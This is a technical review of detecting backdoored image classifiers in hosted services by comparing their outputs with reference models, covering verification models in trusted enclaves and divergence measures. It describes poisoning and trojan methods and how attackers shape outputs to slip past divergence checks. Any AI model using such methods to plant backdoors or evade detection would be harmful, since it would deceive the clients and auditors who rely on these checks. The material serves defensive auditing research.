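# Detecting Backdoors in Image-Classification Services by Comparing Model Outputs

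## Backdoored image classifiers and the services that run them

An image classifier has a backdoor, or trojan, when someone has deliberately built in a second behaviour that appears only when an image carries a mark the attacker chose. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee) gives the example of a face recogniser. The altered model still correctly identifies Chris Pine and Bae Doona in ordinary photographs, but it labels them, or anyone else, as "A. J. Buckley" when they wear a particular pair of glasses. If the recogniser controls entry to a building or a payment app, anyone wearing the glasses can get into whatever Buckley has access to.

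People who rely on a classifier often do not run it. Companies sell machine learning as a service, in which a customer sends images and gets classifications back, or sends training data and gets a trained model back. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, pointed out early on that few businesses have the computing power to train large networks themselves, so they hand the job to a party they cannot watch. An auditor checking such a service may be a client, the model's owner or a public authority. Auditors usually have only black-box access, which means they can send images and read the answers but cannot see the weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. They can still send the same images to a trusted reference model and compare the outputs. How well this works depends heavily on who was in a position to tamper and what the auditor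 knew beforehand.

### What a classifier returns

For each image, the last layer of the network computes one number per class. These numbers are the logits, and they can have any size and sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of class *i* and the sum runs over all classes. Take logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox". Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. That list is the posterior vector. The class with the highest probability, "cat", is the top-1 label.

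Converting logits to probabilities, and then to a top-1 label, loses information at each step. Adding 10 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so nobody can recover the original logits from the probabilities. The top-1 label would still be "cat" if the model were much less certain, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Some services return all the probabilities, some return a few of the highest-ranking labels, and some return only the top one. He and colleagues expect a check to get harder as the service returns less.

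In the face example the glasses are the trigger and "A. J. Buckley" is the target class. Two numbers describe how good a backdoor is from the attacker's side, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them like this:

clean accuracy = Pr[ *f*(*x*) = *y* ]

attack success rate = Pr[ *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t* ]

Here *x* is an image from an ordinary test set, *y* its true class, *f* the model's top-1 label, *T* the operation that adds the trigger, and *t* the target class. The attacker wants both numbers to be high. The second formula includes images that already belong to the target class, so an accurate model with no backdoor scores about 10% on a test set with ten equally large classes. An attack success rate is meaningful only above that chance level.

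### How a backdoor gets in

The oldest way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added a small pattern (the trigger) to the copies, gave them the label they wanted, and trained the network on both the originals and the copies. The network learned its ordinary task and also learned to associate the trigger with that label. In their traffic-sign experiment, the trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, and the networks classified more than 90% of stop signs carrying it as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

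Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker needs very few such images and can make them hard to spot. Their attacker knows nothing about the model or the rest of the data and can only slip in a few pictures. One of their methods blends a pattern *k* over the whole image *x*:

*x*′ = α*k* + (1 − α)*x*

Pictures blended with a pattern of random noise at α = 0.2 look nearly normal. After 115 of these poisoned pictures had gone into the training data, the attacker could blend the same pattern in more strongly (α = 0.5) during the attack and succeed 97% of the time. Another method pastes a picture of sunglasses onto faces. With 57 poisoned images in a dataset of around 600,000, its success rate was about 90%. When Chen and colleagues blended the accessory in faintly during training, 57 images were still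 enough for purple sunglasses, but the success rate for large black-framed glasses was 7.25%. They suspect that the thin frames change too little of the face.

An attacker who has the finished model does not need its training data. In the trojan attack that He and colleagues describe, the attacker picks neurons that strongly affect the output, then retrains the weights between those neurons and the last layer on images with the trigger. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents *TrojanNet*, a tiny module that the attacker inserts into an existing model without retraining it and that can target any output class. Gu and colleagues had earlier considered a separate trigger-detecting network to be the attacker's ideal design, but ruled it out because their customer specifies the architecture and receives the weights, which leaves no room for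 extra parts. Customers of a hosted service see only its outputs and cannot check the architecture, so an attacker can use this method there.

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a natural kind of image rather than an added pattern. The attacker adds training images of something outside the task and labels them all as one of the task's classes. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) created such backdoors by adding images from either a single category outside the task or a whole group of them to one randomly chosen class.

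*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) notes that "Trojan" and "backdoor" are synonyms in this literature, and lists hiding places outside the model file, such as the software libraries that execute the model and the hardware it runs on. Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022) reported in *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* that triggers that are harder to see usually have lower attack success rates, though they already knew of attacks designed to be both hard to see and successful.

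The more recent survey by Abbasi and colleagues covers a wider range of attacks. Some now generate a different trigger for every image, or slightly warp the picture instead of adding a pattern. Others change the model after training. In one line of work, the attacker prepares a model that looks harmless until a single bit flips in the memory of the machine running it. In another, from 2025, the attacker implants a working trojan in an ordinary model by altering one bit. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the classical defences, which clean the training data or reconstruct the trigger, work against a reusable patch but struggle with image-specific triggers and edited weights.

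Bit flips are the most awkward of these for an auditor, because they can alter a model after it has passed every inspection on delivery. Comparing outputs can detect a trojan whether it is in the weights, an added module or a library, but only if the trojan changes the answers to the images the auditor compares, and most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

### Why a test on clean images does not reveal it

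Suppose a company buys the face recogniser and tests it on ordinary photographs before accepting it. Chen and colleagues' test set has ten photographs of each of 1,283 people. Their model trained on clean data classified 97.83% of the photographs correctly, and the models poisoned with glasses scored between 97.50% and 98.00%. The clean model's score falls inside that range, so the company cannot tell from accuracy which kind of model it has bought.

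A few stray triggers in the test set would hardly help. If a share *q* of the test images carries the trigger, accuracy falls by at most *q* times the attack success rate. Say ten of the 12,830 photographs happen to show somebody in the right sunglasses, and the attack works on nine. Accuracy drops by 0.07 percentage points, about a seventh of the spread among the poisoned models, and the nine errors join nearly 300 honest ones. (All nine would carry the same wrong name, which a tester who read through the errors one by one might notice.)

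Gu and colleagues found similar results. On handwritten digits, their single-target backdoors raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points. On clean traffic-sign images, the network without a backdoor had an average accuracy of 90.0%, and the three backdoored networks had 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. But the network with the bomb trigger classified only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. A buyer who had the per-class accuracy of a model without a backdoor would have had good reason to question that drop, but one whose contract set only a minimum average might well have accepted the network.

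### Who can tamper, and what the auditor has to compare with

*A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation of Machine Learning-as-a-Service Inference* (Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues, 2023) considers an honest provider whose clients need answers too quickly to wait for a distant data centre. The provider therefore places its classifier, the service model, on edge servers near the clients. Strangers may own these servers, and some may be just laptops or phones. The client trusts the provider but not the server. The server's operator can read and rewrite the service model, retrain it on poisoned images, add a trojan module, or leave the model unchanged and falsify the posterior vector before returning it.

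The client trusts only one part of the server, a trusted execution environment, which is an isolated region of the processor whose code and data the operator cannot read or alter. The provider runs a verification model there, a smaller network it has trained to imitate the service model. Each request returns two posterior vectors, one from each model, and the client uses a detector the provider supplies to compare them. Kumar and colleagues assume the attacker knows how this defence works.

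He et al. consider an owner who uploads a finished model to a cloud service, which then serves it to the public. An intruder may alter the deployed model, or the cloud company may do so itself, for instance by swapping in a compressed version to save storage. The owner trusts only their local copy, whose weights they know, and can use it to compute what the intact model returns for any image. They can query the deployed copy only through the public interface, paying per query like everyone else. The owner also wants the test images to look like ordinary traffic, because an operator who recognised them could treat them differently. A mismatch between the two copies' outputs is evidence that somebody has changed the deployed model, but it is not by itself evidence of a backdoor, since compression causes mismatches too.

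Berta and colleagues consider a scenario in which the provider itself is suspected of training backdoors into its models. To check, a consumer protection authority goes mystery shopping, ordering a model as an ordinary customer would. The authority supplies the training images and knows the architecture and training settings, but it has no clean copy of the model it receives. It cannot reproduce one by retraining, because the same data and settings produce somewhat different weights on every run, for reasons such as the unpredictable order of parallel computations. A dishonest provider can therefore pass off the changes a backdoor makes to the weights as normal variation.

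The authority can, however, train its own models on machines it trusts and measure how much honestly trained models differ from each other. It can also query the model it ordered with any images it likes. Some tests in this scenario need more than black-box access, because the authority has to use the suspect model's internals to compute the test images.

The cloud customer has an exact original to compare with, the edge client has a smaller imitation, and the authority has only models made from the same recipe. An exact original should give the same answers as an intact copy. An imitation or a model from the same recipe will sometimes give a different answer even when nobody has cheated, so the auditor needs to know how often this happens before treating a difference as evidence.

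Most of the measurements for edge servers and for provider-trained models come from four public collections of images:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, with 600 images per class.
- ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.
- Imagenette consists of ten of the ImageNet classes.

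If the classes are equally large, a trigger that has no effect will still appear to succeed on about 10% of CIFAR-10 images and about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K images, because the datasets have 10 and 1,000 classes respectively.

### A backdoored model or a triggered answer

An auditor may want to know whether a model contains a backdoor, or whether a trigger caused one particular answer. Berta and colleagues call detectors for the first question model-level and detectors for the second input-level. SCALE-UP, an existing method they tested, is an input-level detector. It multiplies the pixel values of an incoming image and checks whether the predicted class stays the same, because triggered images tend to keep their class under such changes more consistently than clean ones do.

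The two questions require different evidence. An auditor judging an answer has the suspicious image, and if it carries a trigger, the backdoor is active and the output is wrong. When judging a model, the auditor normally has no triggered image and doesn't know what one would look like. Berta and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to use SCALE-UP on whole models. They had only clean images to feed it, so they had to pool its scores over a set of images and look for a difference in the total.

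Knowing whether a model has a backdoor only partly settles whether a particular answer is correct, and vice versa. A thousand correct answers do not prove that a model has no backdoor, because perhaps none of the images carried the trigger. A single wrong answer does not prove that it has one, because the server may have changed the output afterwards, or the image may be an adversarial example, which is an image that somebody has altered very slightly so that even a model without a backdoor gets it wrong. A client who knows that a model has a backdoor still does not know which of its earlier answers were wrong.

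The edge client has to decide whether to trust each answer as it arrives, but it can tolerate missing a backdoor that nobody is using. The cloud customer and the authority have to determine whether the model itself has a backdoor, if possible before anyone has used the trigger.

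## Choosing a reference model and measuring how far outputs diverge

The choice of reference mostly determines how far an honest service's outputs differ from it. The reference can be an exact copy of the service model, a smaller model distilled from it, or a pool of models trained with the same recipe. Some tests use no reference.

### An exact copy

The cloud customer, who kept the original model, has the best possible reference. Using it takes little computation, because the customer only has to run it once on each test image and save the outputs. An intact service should return the same numbers, apart from rounding.

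Rounding can change a model's outputs slightly. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network adds up millions of products, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural-network routines, does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results across chip architectures for any of the routines.

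With fixed hardware and software and deterministic routines, a verifier can rerun the model once and require exactly equal outputs, as *DiFR* (2025) notes for language models. Someone querying a public interface usually cannot choose the chip, so the owner has to allow a small tolerance. For image models, *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) treats a numerical difference as harmless when the leading class is well ahead, and as visible when it changes which class leads. Ordinary rounding will not change the top label of an image that scores 0.84 for "cat" and 0.11 for "dog". It may change the label if the top two scores are equal to the sixth decimal place, so an owner who sees only labels should be wary of using such an image.

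If the network contains batch normalisation layers, the owner's copy also has to include the statistics those layers accumulated during training, which they use to rescale the signals inside the network. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that two networks with these layers could make different predictions even when their weights were identical.

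### A smaller distilled model

The edge client needs an answer quickly, and a second full-size model running in the trusted execution environment would slow it down. The provider therefore distils a smaller one. In distillation, a "student" network trains on the posterior vectors of a "teacher" network, often instead of the true labels. The trainer usually divides the logits by a temperature *τ* first:

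*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*τ*)

A temperature above 1 raises the small probabilities, so the student learns more from them. At *τ* = 4, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23, compared with 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at *τ* = 1. The provider has to train an extra model and run it on each request, but this model can be much smaller than the service model. In one pair that Kumar and colleagues tested, the service model has 66.7 million weights and the verification model has 5.3 million.

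A student model can disagree with its teacher on many images even when the two have the same architecture. On handwritten digits, Stanton and colleagues trained a student that chose the same top-1 label as its teacher on over 99% of test images. Agreement was 85.5% on ImageNet and 77.2% on CIFAR-100 with a small network called ResNet-20. In all three cases the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it could have matched the teacher perfectly, but training didn't find the weights to do so. In a variant of the CIFAR-100 experiment, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%. Agreement came close to 100% when the student started from a mixture containing at least 37.5% of the teacher's final weights, but a provider who wants a smaller model cannot do this, because the smaller model's weights do not correspond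 to the teacher's. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) also reports agreement below 100% in all its experiments with students and teachers of the same architecture.

Some of the agreement between two classifiers comes from both being right, rather than from one imitating the other. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, both are right on at least a fraction *a* + *b* − 1 of the images, so they must agree on at least that many. Stanton and colleagues checked for this by training students on a different teacher, and these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how often two models agree. Kumar and colleagues' EfficientNet pair has accuracies of 79.7% and 72.2% on ImageNet, so the two models could agree on anywhere from about 52% to 92% of the images. A provider should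 measure how often its own two models disagree rather than infer it from their accuracies.

### A pool of retrained models, or no reference

The authority has no copy to use as a reference, and it cannot trust a student distilled from the model it suspects. It can instead train a pool of its own models with different random seeds, but this kind of reference takes the most computation. Berta and colleagues trained 14 clean and 14 backdoored models for each of their pools, far fewer than the more than 1,000 models that some earlier detectors needed.

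Retrained models differ a lot even when no one has tampered with them. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found substantial disagreement between repeated training runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The runs disagreed most on images the models got wrong, but they also disagreed on correctly classified images.

Error rates give a rule of thumb for how often two honest models should disagree. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) showed that two networks trained on the same data with different seeds disagree about as often as a single network is wrong. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) put the error rate at typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate when the networks differ only in starting weights or data order. By this rule, two honest models with 5% error should disagree on roughly 4% to 5% of images.

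Stanton and colleagues' CIFAR-100 teacher was wrong on 29.5% of test images, so by this rule a retrained model should disagree with it on about 23% to 29%. The distilled student disagreed on 22.8%, hardly better than plain retraining. On ImageNet, the teacher was wrong on 25.2% and the student disagreed on only 14.5%, so distillation seems to have helped more there, although the 1-to-1.3 range comes from small images.

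A client with no copy, distilled model or training data can still compare a model's outputs with each other. STRIP, a detector that Berta and colleagues describe as similar to SCALE-UP, alters an incoming image in several ways and measures how much the predicted class varies. This requires extra queries for every image, and the client needs to know how stable a clean model's predictions are when the image changes.

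### Formulas for divergence

Let *P* = (*p*₁, …, *p*ₖ) be the posterior vector of the reference model and *Q* = (*q*₁, …, *q*ₖ) that of the service model for the same image. With natural logarithms, the first four measures below are in nats.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two vectors are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes large when the service gives a tiny probability to a class to which the reference gives a high one. Stanton and colleagues measured an average divergence of 0.217 between a teacher and its student on ImageNet, and 0.84 on CIFAR-100, so the divergence can be well above zero even without a backdoor.

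*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) and *D*(*Q* ‖ *P*) generally differ. Jeffreys divergence removes the asymmetry by averaging them:

*J*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) + ½ *D*(*Q* ‖ *P*) = ½ Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Some writers leave out the halves and get values twice as large, which matters to anyone borrowing a threshold.

Kumar and colleagues use the half-sum, *J*, and wrongly call it bounded. With two classes, if the reference gives "cat" a probability of 1 − *ε* and the service gives it *ε*, then *J* = (1 − 2*ε*) ln((1 − *ε*)/*ε*), which is 4.5 for *ε* = 0.01, 13.8 for *ε* = 0.000001, and grows without limit as *ε* shrinks. Their CIFAR-10 averages for attacked answers are about 13 to 14 on images where the two models had agreed before the attack. If one model gives a class exactly zero and the other does not, *J* is infinite, and a service that rounds its probabilities to two decimals will return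 many zeros. The auditor has to replace them with some small number, and that choice can largely determine the result.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded. It compares each vector with their average, *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*):

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q* ‖ *M*)

Each *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ is at most twice the corresponding *m*ᵢ, so no logarithm can exceed ln 2. The total therefore has a maximum of ln 2, about 0.693, and stays finite even when some probabilities are zero.

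Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers:

*H*(*P*, *Q*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ = *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The last term depends only on the uncertainty in the reference model's output. When that uncertainty is high, the image gets a high score even if the service returns exactly the same probabilities.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the lowest cost of turning one vector into the other by moving probability between classes:

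*W*(*P*, *Q*) = min Σᵢⱼ *γ*ᵢⱼ *d*(*i*, *j*)

where *γ*ᵢⱼ is the amount moved from class *i* to class *j*, *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between the two classes, and the minimum runs over all ways of turning *P* into *Q*. Somebody has to decide how far apart "cat" and "dog" are. If all classes are one unit apart, *W* is half the sum of the absolute differences |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ| and cannot exceed 1. Kumar and colleagues do not state their distances, but one of their averages on ImageNet is 85, so they must have used something else. Differences between class numbers would produce values of that size. In that case mistaking class 3 for class 4 counts for much less than mistaking it for class 900, regardless of what the images show.

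Cosine distance works on the logits, *z* for the reference and *z*′ for the service:

*C*(*z*, *z*′) = 1 − (*z* · *z*′) / (‖*z*‖ ‖*z*′‖)

It ranges from 0 to 2 and ignores the overall scale. Logits of (4, 2, 1) and (8, 4, 2) are at distance 0, although the top probability is 0.84 in one case and 0.98 in the other. This is convenient when honest models differ mainly in how confident they are, and it may be part of the reason why Berta and colleagues found it the most reliable of the five measures they compared on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. (The others were Kullback–Leibler divergence, cross-entropy, cosine distance between probabilities, and a plain check of whether the labels differ.)

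However, few auditors will see logits, and probabilities determine logits only up to an added constant, which affects cosine distance. For example, adding 10 to each of the logits (4, 2, 1) leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the new vector is at a cosine distance of 0.075 from the original. An auditor who has only probabilities could remove the constant by taking their logarithms and subtracting the mean from each vector, though this measure differs slightly from the one Berta and colleagues tested.

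### An example with three classes

Suppose the reference model gives an image "cat", "dog" and "fox" probabilities of (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), and a service without a backdoor returns (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). If the image contains a trigger for the target class "dog", a backdoored service returns (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), while the reference, which has no backdoor, still returns (0.85, 0.10, 0.05).

For the honest service, the three terms (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ) are 0.003, 0.011 and 0.010. The Jeffreys divergence is half their sum, or 0.012 nats. For the triggered answer, the terms are 3.11, 1.98 and 0.06, which give a divergence of 2.58 nats, more than 200 times as much. Most of this divergence comes from "cat", to which the reference model assigns a very high probability and the service assigns a probability near zero.

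| Measure | Honest answer | Triggered answer | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kullback–Leibler, *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) | 0.013 | 3.04 | none |
| Kullback–Leibler, *D*(*Q* ‖ *P*) | 0.011 | 2.11 | none |
| Jeffreys (half-sum) | 0.012 | 2.58 | none |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.003 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.53 | 3.56 | none |
| Wasserstein-1, all classes one unit apart | 0.05 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Cosine distance, log-probabilities with mean subtracted | 0.00001 | 1.15 | 2 |

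Every measure separates the two answers easily. Cross-entropy does so by the smallest factor, because even two identical answers would score 0.52 on this image. The honest answer's cosine distance is almost zero because the honest service is in effect a slightly more confident version of the reference.

### How an attack changes the divergence

The example is easy because the reference and the honest service agree that the image shows a cat. Kumar and colleagues measured divergence both when two honest models agree and when they don't. They paired a large service model with a smaller model of the same family, for three families of networks and three datasets, and compared outputs before and after a prediction-switching attack, in which the server's operator edits the posterior vector to put a different class on top. These measurements involve no trigger, so they are only indirect evidence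 of what a backdoor would do. We can infer from them that a trigger that makes the service confident in a wrong class should have a similar effect on the posterior vector.

For the ResNet pair, the Jeffreys divergences were as follows (mean ± standard deviation):

| Dataset | Models agree, no attack | Models agree, attack | Models disagree, no attack | Models disagree, attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
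| CIFAR-10 | 0.009 ± 0.009 | 13.09 ± 5.3 | 4.76 ± 1.99 | 1.75 ± 1.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 9.53 ± 3.98 | 4.77 ± 1.69 | 3.67 ± 2.52 |
| ImageNet | 0.035 ± 0.032 | 3.96 ± 2.16 | 1.30 ± 0.56 | 1.07 ± 0.58 |

Where the two models agreed beforehand, the attack raised both the mean and the spread for all three families, and also for the Wasserstein distance. The increase was smaller with more classes. The mean rose about 1,450-fold on CIFAR-10 and 113-fold on ImageNet, but only 12-fold for the EfficientNet pair on ImageNet.

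Where the models naturally disagreed, the attack had the opposite effect, lowering the mean divergence in every combination of dataset, model family and measure. Kumar and colleagues write that it also lowered the spread, but their figures support this less well. The spread of the Jeffreys divergence fell for all three families on CIFAR-10, but it rose on CIFAR-100 and rose slightly on ImageNet for the ResNet and DenseNet pairs. (One CIFAR-100 entry, a spread of 0.035 around a mean of 5.67, looks like a copying error.) The spread of the Wasserstein distance fell in eight of nine cases.

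Tampering can bring two models' outputs closer together. Suppose the probabilities for "cat", "dog" and a third class are (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) from the reference and (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) from the service, and the correct answer is "cat". The Jeffreys divergence between them is 0.34. If the operator swaps the service's top two probabilities, it returns (0.28, 0.70, 0.02), and the divergence drops to 0.016 because the attack has replaced the correct answer with the same mistake the reference makes.

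The service's second choice will often be the class the reference model picked when there are only ten classes, but less often when there are a thousand, because many more wrong classes are possible. This would explain why the mean fell by 63% to 78% on CIFAR-10 but only by 14% to 23% on the two larger datasets.

### Why a single threshold fails

Rejecting any answer whose divergence exceeds a fixed threshold works when the reference is an exact copy, because the models rarely disagree naturally and the threshold can sit just above the rounding error. With a distilled reference, the rule works poorly even for ResNet on CIFAR-10. A threshold of 3 would flag most of the honest disagreements, which have a mean divergence of 4.76, and let through most of the attacks on images where the models had disagreed, which have a mean divergence of 1.75. Raising the threshold to 8 would prevent most of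 the false alarms, but it would still let through the attacks on those images, along with some of the attacks on images where the models had agreed.

The same threshold of 8 would be nearly useless on ImageNet, where attacked answers average about 4 at most. Lowering it doesn't fix the problem, because the distributions overlap. For the ResNet pair, one standard deviation above the mean for honest disagreement is 1.86, while one standard deviation below the mean for attacks on agreeing models is 1.80. Disagreements are also more common on ImageNet because both models are less accurate, so more answers fall in the range where the threshold works worst.

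An attacker who knows about the check can make a backdoor even harder to detect. One attack Kumar and colleagues consider replaces the top two probabilities with their average, then raises the wrong class very slightly above the other. In the three-class example, this changes the honest answer to roughly (0.485, 0.485, 0.03), with "dog" very slightly ahead. The Jeffreys divergence falls from 2.58 to 0.41, not far above the 0.34 for the honest disagreement between "cat" and "dog".

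Kumar and colleagues conclude that the right threshold depends on the model and the data, and that no single cut-off can match the boundary between honest and attacked answers. They replace the threshold with a small neural network trained to classify the two posterior vectors. The authority can still use a threshold, calibrated on its pool, because it judges whole models. It combines the distances over many images, so one honest disagreement cannot decide the verdict alone.

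### When the service returns only labels

When a service returns only the top-1 label, each comparison shows only whether the two models' labels match. None of the divergences above can be calculated, and an ordinary disagreement looks the same as an attack. In the three-class example, an attacked answer of (0.485, 0.485, 0.03) and a triggered one of (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) would both be returned as "dog".

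How much a mismatch reveals depends on the reference. An owner with an exact copy of the model can treat a single mismatch as strong evidence of a change, provided the leading class was well ahead. A client with a distilled model can't, because two models without backdoors may also disagree. If they disagree on 14.5% of images, as Stanton and colleagues' ImageNet pair did, 1,000 clean images will produce about 145 mismatches, with a standard deviation of about 11. Five triggered images would add too few mismatches to distinguish from chance variation.

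A reference model is also harder to build when the service returns only labels. An auditor who distils one from such a service has to train the student only on labels, without information about the other classes. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared training with and without that information and found that using labels alone consistently reduced the benefit of distillation, especially when the student had few images to learn from. An auditor who pays for every query is likely to have few images.

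## Checking each answer with a small verification model

A fixed threshold cannot distinguish an attack from natural disagreement between a service model and a smaller one. In Fides, a system by Kumar and colleagues, the provider therefore trains a detector in advance to check each pair of answers for an attack, and gives it to the client. The provider also trains the service model, a small verification model, and a network meant to recover the correct class after an attack.

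### Building the verification model

The provider first trains the service model on its own private data in the usual way. For the verification model it takes a much smaller network that somebody has already trained on public images, and freezes all of it except the last layer. It trains that layer to imitate the service model and then compares the accuracy of the two models. If the small model has not yet reached a set fraction *λ* of the service model's accuracy, the provider unfreezes the next layer back and trains again. With *λ* = 0.95 and a service model that is right on 80% of images, it stops once the small model passes 76%. (The printed pseudocode has *λ* on the other side of the comparison. Anyone who implemented it that way would go on unfreezing layers until the small model was about 5% better than the large one, which will rarely happen.)

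Kumar and colleagues call this procedure greedy distillation transfer learning. In their tests, it produced more accurate models than either distilling from scratch or ordinary fine-tuning, and each pass through the data took about as long as in fine-tuning.

For each training image, the verification model's loss is

*L* = −*α* Σᵢ *q*ᵢ′ ln *p*ᵢ′ − (1 − *α*) ln *p*(*y*)

Here *q*ᵢ′ and *p*ᵢ′ are the probabilities that the service model and the verification model give to class *i* after dividing their logits by a temperature *τ*, and *p*(*y*) is the verification model's ordinary probability for the true class *y*. The first term is smallest when the small model reproduces all of the service model's probabilities, including the low ones for wrong classes. The second is the usual training loss and depends only on the true label. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The provider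 also multiplies the gradients by *τ*², because a higher temperature makes them smaller. (The printed formula divides the small model's output itself by the temperature. If that output is a probability, the division only adds a constant, so the version above uses the standard form.)

At a temperature of 1, the loss is lowest when the verification model returns the mixture *αQ* + (1 − *α*)*Y*, where *Q* is the service model's posterior vector and *Y* has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the image shows a cat, and the service model gives "cat", "dog" and "fox" probabilities of (0.28, 0.70, 0.02). With *α* = 0.9 the mixture is (0.352, 0.63, 0.018), which still favors "dog", but with *α* = 0.3 it is (0.784, 0.21, 0.006), which favors "cat". The provider starts with a high *α* and lowers it during training, so the verification model first learns to imitate the service model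 and later uses the labels to learn where the service model is wrong. This should make the verification model more accurate, but it also makes the two models disagree more often on images the service model gets wrong.

Finally, the provider quantises the small model, storing its weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. This needs no further training and cuts storage to about a quarter. The smallest verification model has 5.3 million weights, so it shrinks from about 21 megabytes to about 5.

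### How accurate the two models are

Kumar and colleagues tested three pairs of networks. In each cell below, the service model comes first and the verification model second.

| Pair | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 / ResNet-50 | 60.4 / 25.6 | 93.77 / 93.38 | 76.99 / 77.31 | 73.01 / 70.65 |
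| DenseNet-201 / DenseNet-121 | 20.2 / 8.1 | 94.93 / 95.30 | 78.69 / 76.13 | 73.32 / 69.74 |
| EfficientNet-B7 / EfficientNet-B0 | 66.7 / 5.3 | 96.74 / 96.91 | 83.79 / 83.41 | 79.73 / 72.16 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the verification model is more accurate than the service model in three of the six cases, so it is unclear why the client needs the service model. The verification model has to run for every request anyway, and the server's operator cannot alter its answer. A client who used that answer would lose at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy in five of the six cases and would need no detector.

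On ImageNet, the client would lose between 2.4 and 7.6 percentage points of accuracy by using the small model alone, so the service model is worth having. But with a gap of 7.6 points, the two models must disagree on at least 7.6% of images even without a backdoor. Conditions for the check are therefore worst when the client has the most reason to want the larger model.

### One request from start to finish

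The server has to install the models before it can answer requests. The operator describes the machine to the provider, including its memory and bandwidth, and the provider sends the service model, an encrypted verification model and configuration files. The server loads the encrypted model into an enclave, a region of memory protected by the trusted execution environment. The provider then carries out remote attestation, in which the processor signs a measurement of the code in the enclave and the provider compares it with the expected value. If they match, the provider sends the decryption key straight to the enclave, so the operator never sees the verification model's weights.

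A request then goes as follows:

1. The client opens an encrypted channel to the enclave and attests it again, using reference values that came with the provider's app.
2. The client sends the image to the enclave, which decrypts it and passes a copy to the service model outside.
3. Both models classify the image.
4. Both posterior vectors return to the client. The verification model's vector travels over the attested channel, and the service model's can use any connection.
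5. The client's detector looks at the two answers and accepts or rejects the result.

The image goes to the enclave first because a dishonest operator could otherwise send the verification model a different image. Alternatively, the client can send the image to both models itself. When both models receive an image with a trigger, a backdoored service model returns the target class, while a verification model with no backdoor should be mostly unaffected by the trigger and classify the rest of the image.

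Attestation tells the client which code and weights the enclave is running. It cannot tell the client whether those weights contain a backdoor.

### Training the detector without known attacks

The detector is a small network with three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units. Kumar and colleagues train it against a second network, the generator, which produces forged answers. The detector learns to tell these from honest answers, while the generator learns to produce forgeries that the detector accepts. The provider doesn't supply a list of attacks, triggers or altered images, because a detector trained on examples of known attacks might miss variations on them.

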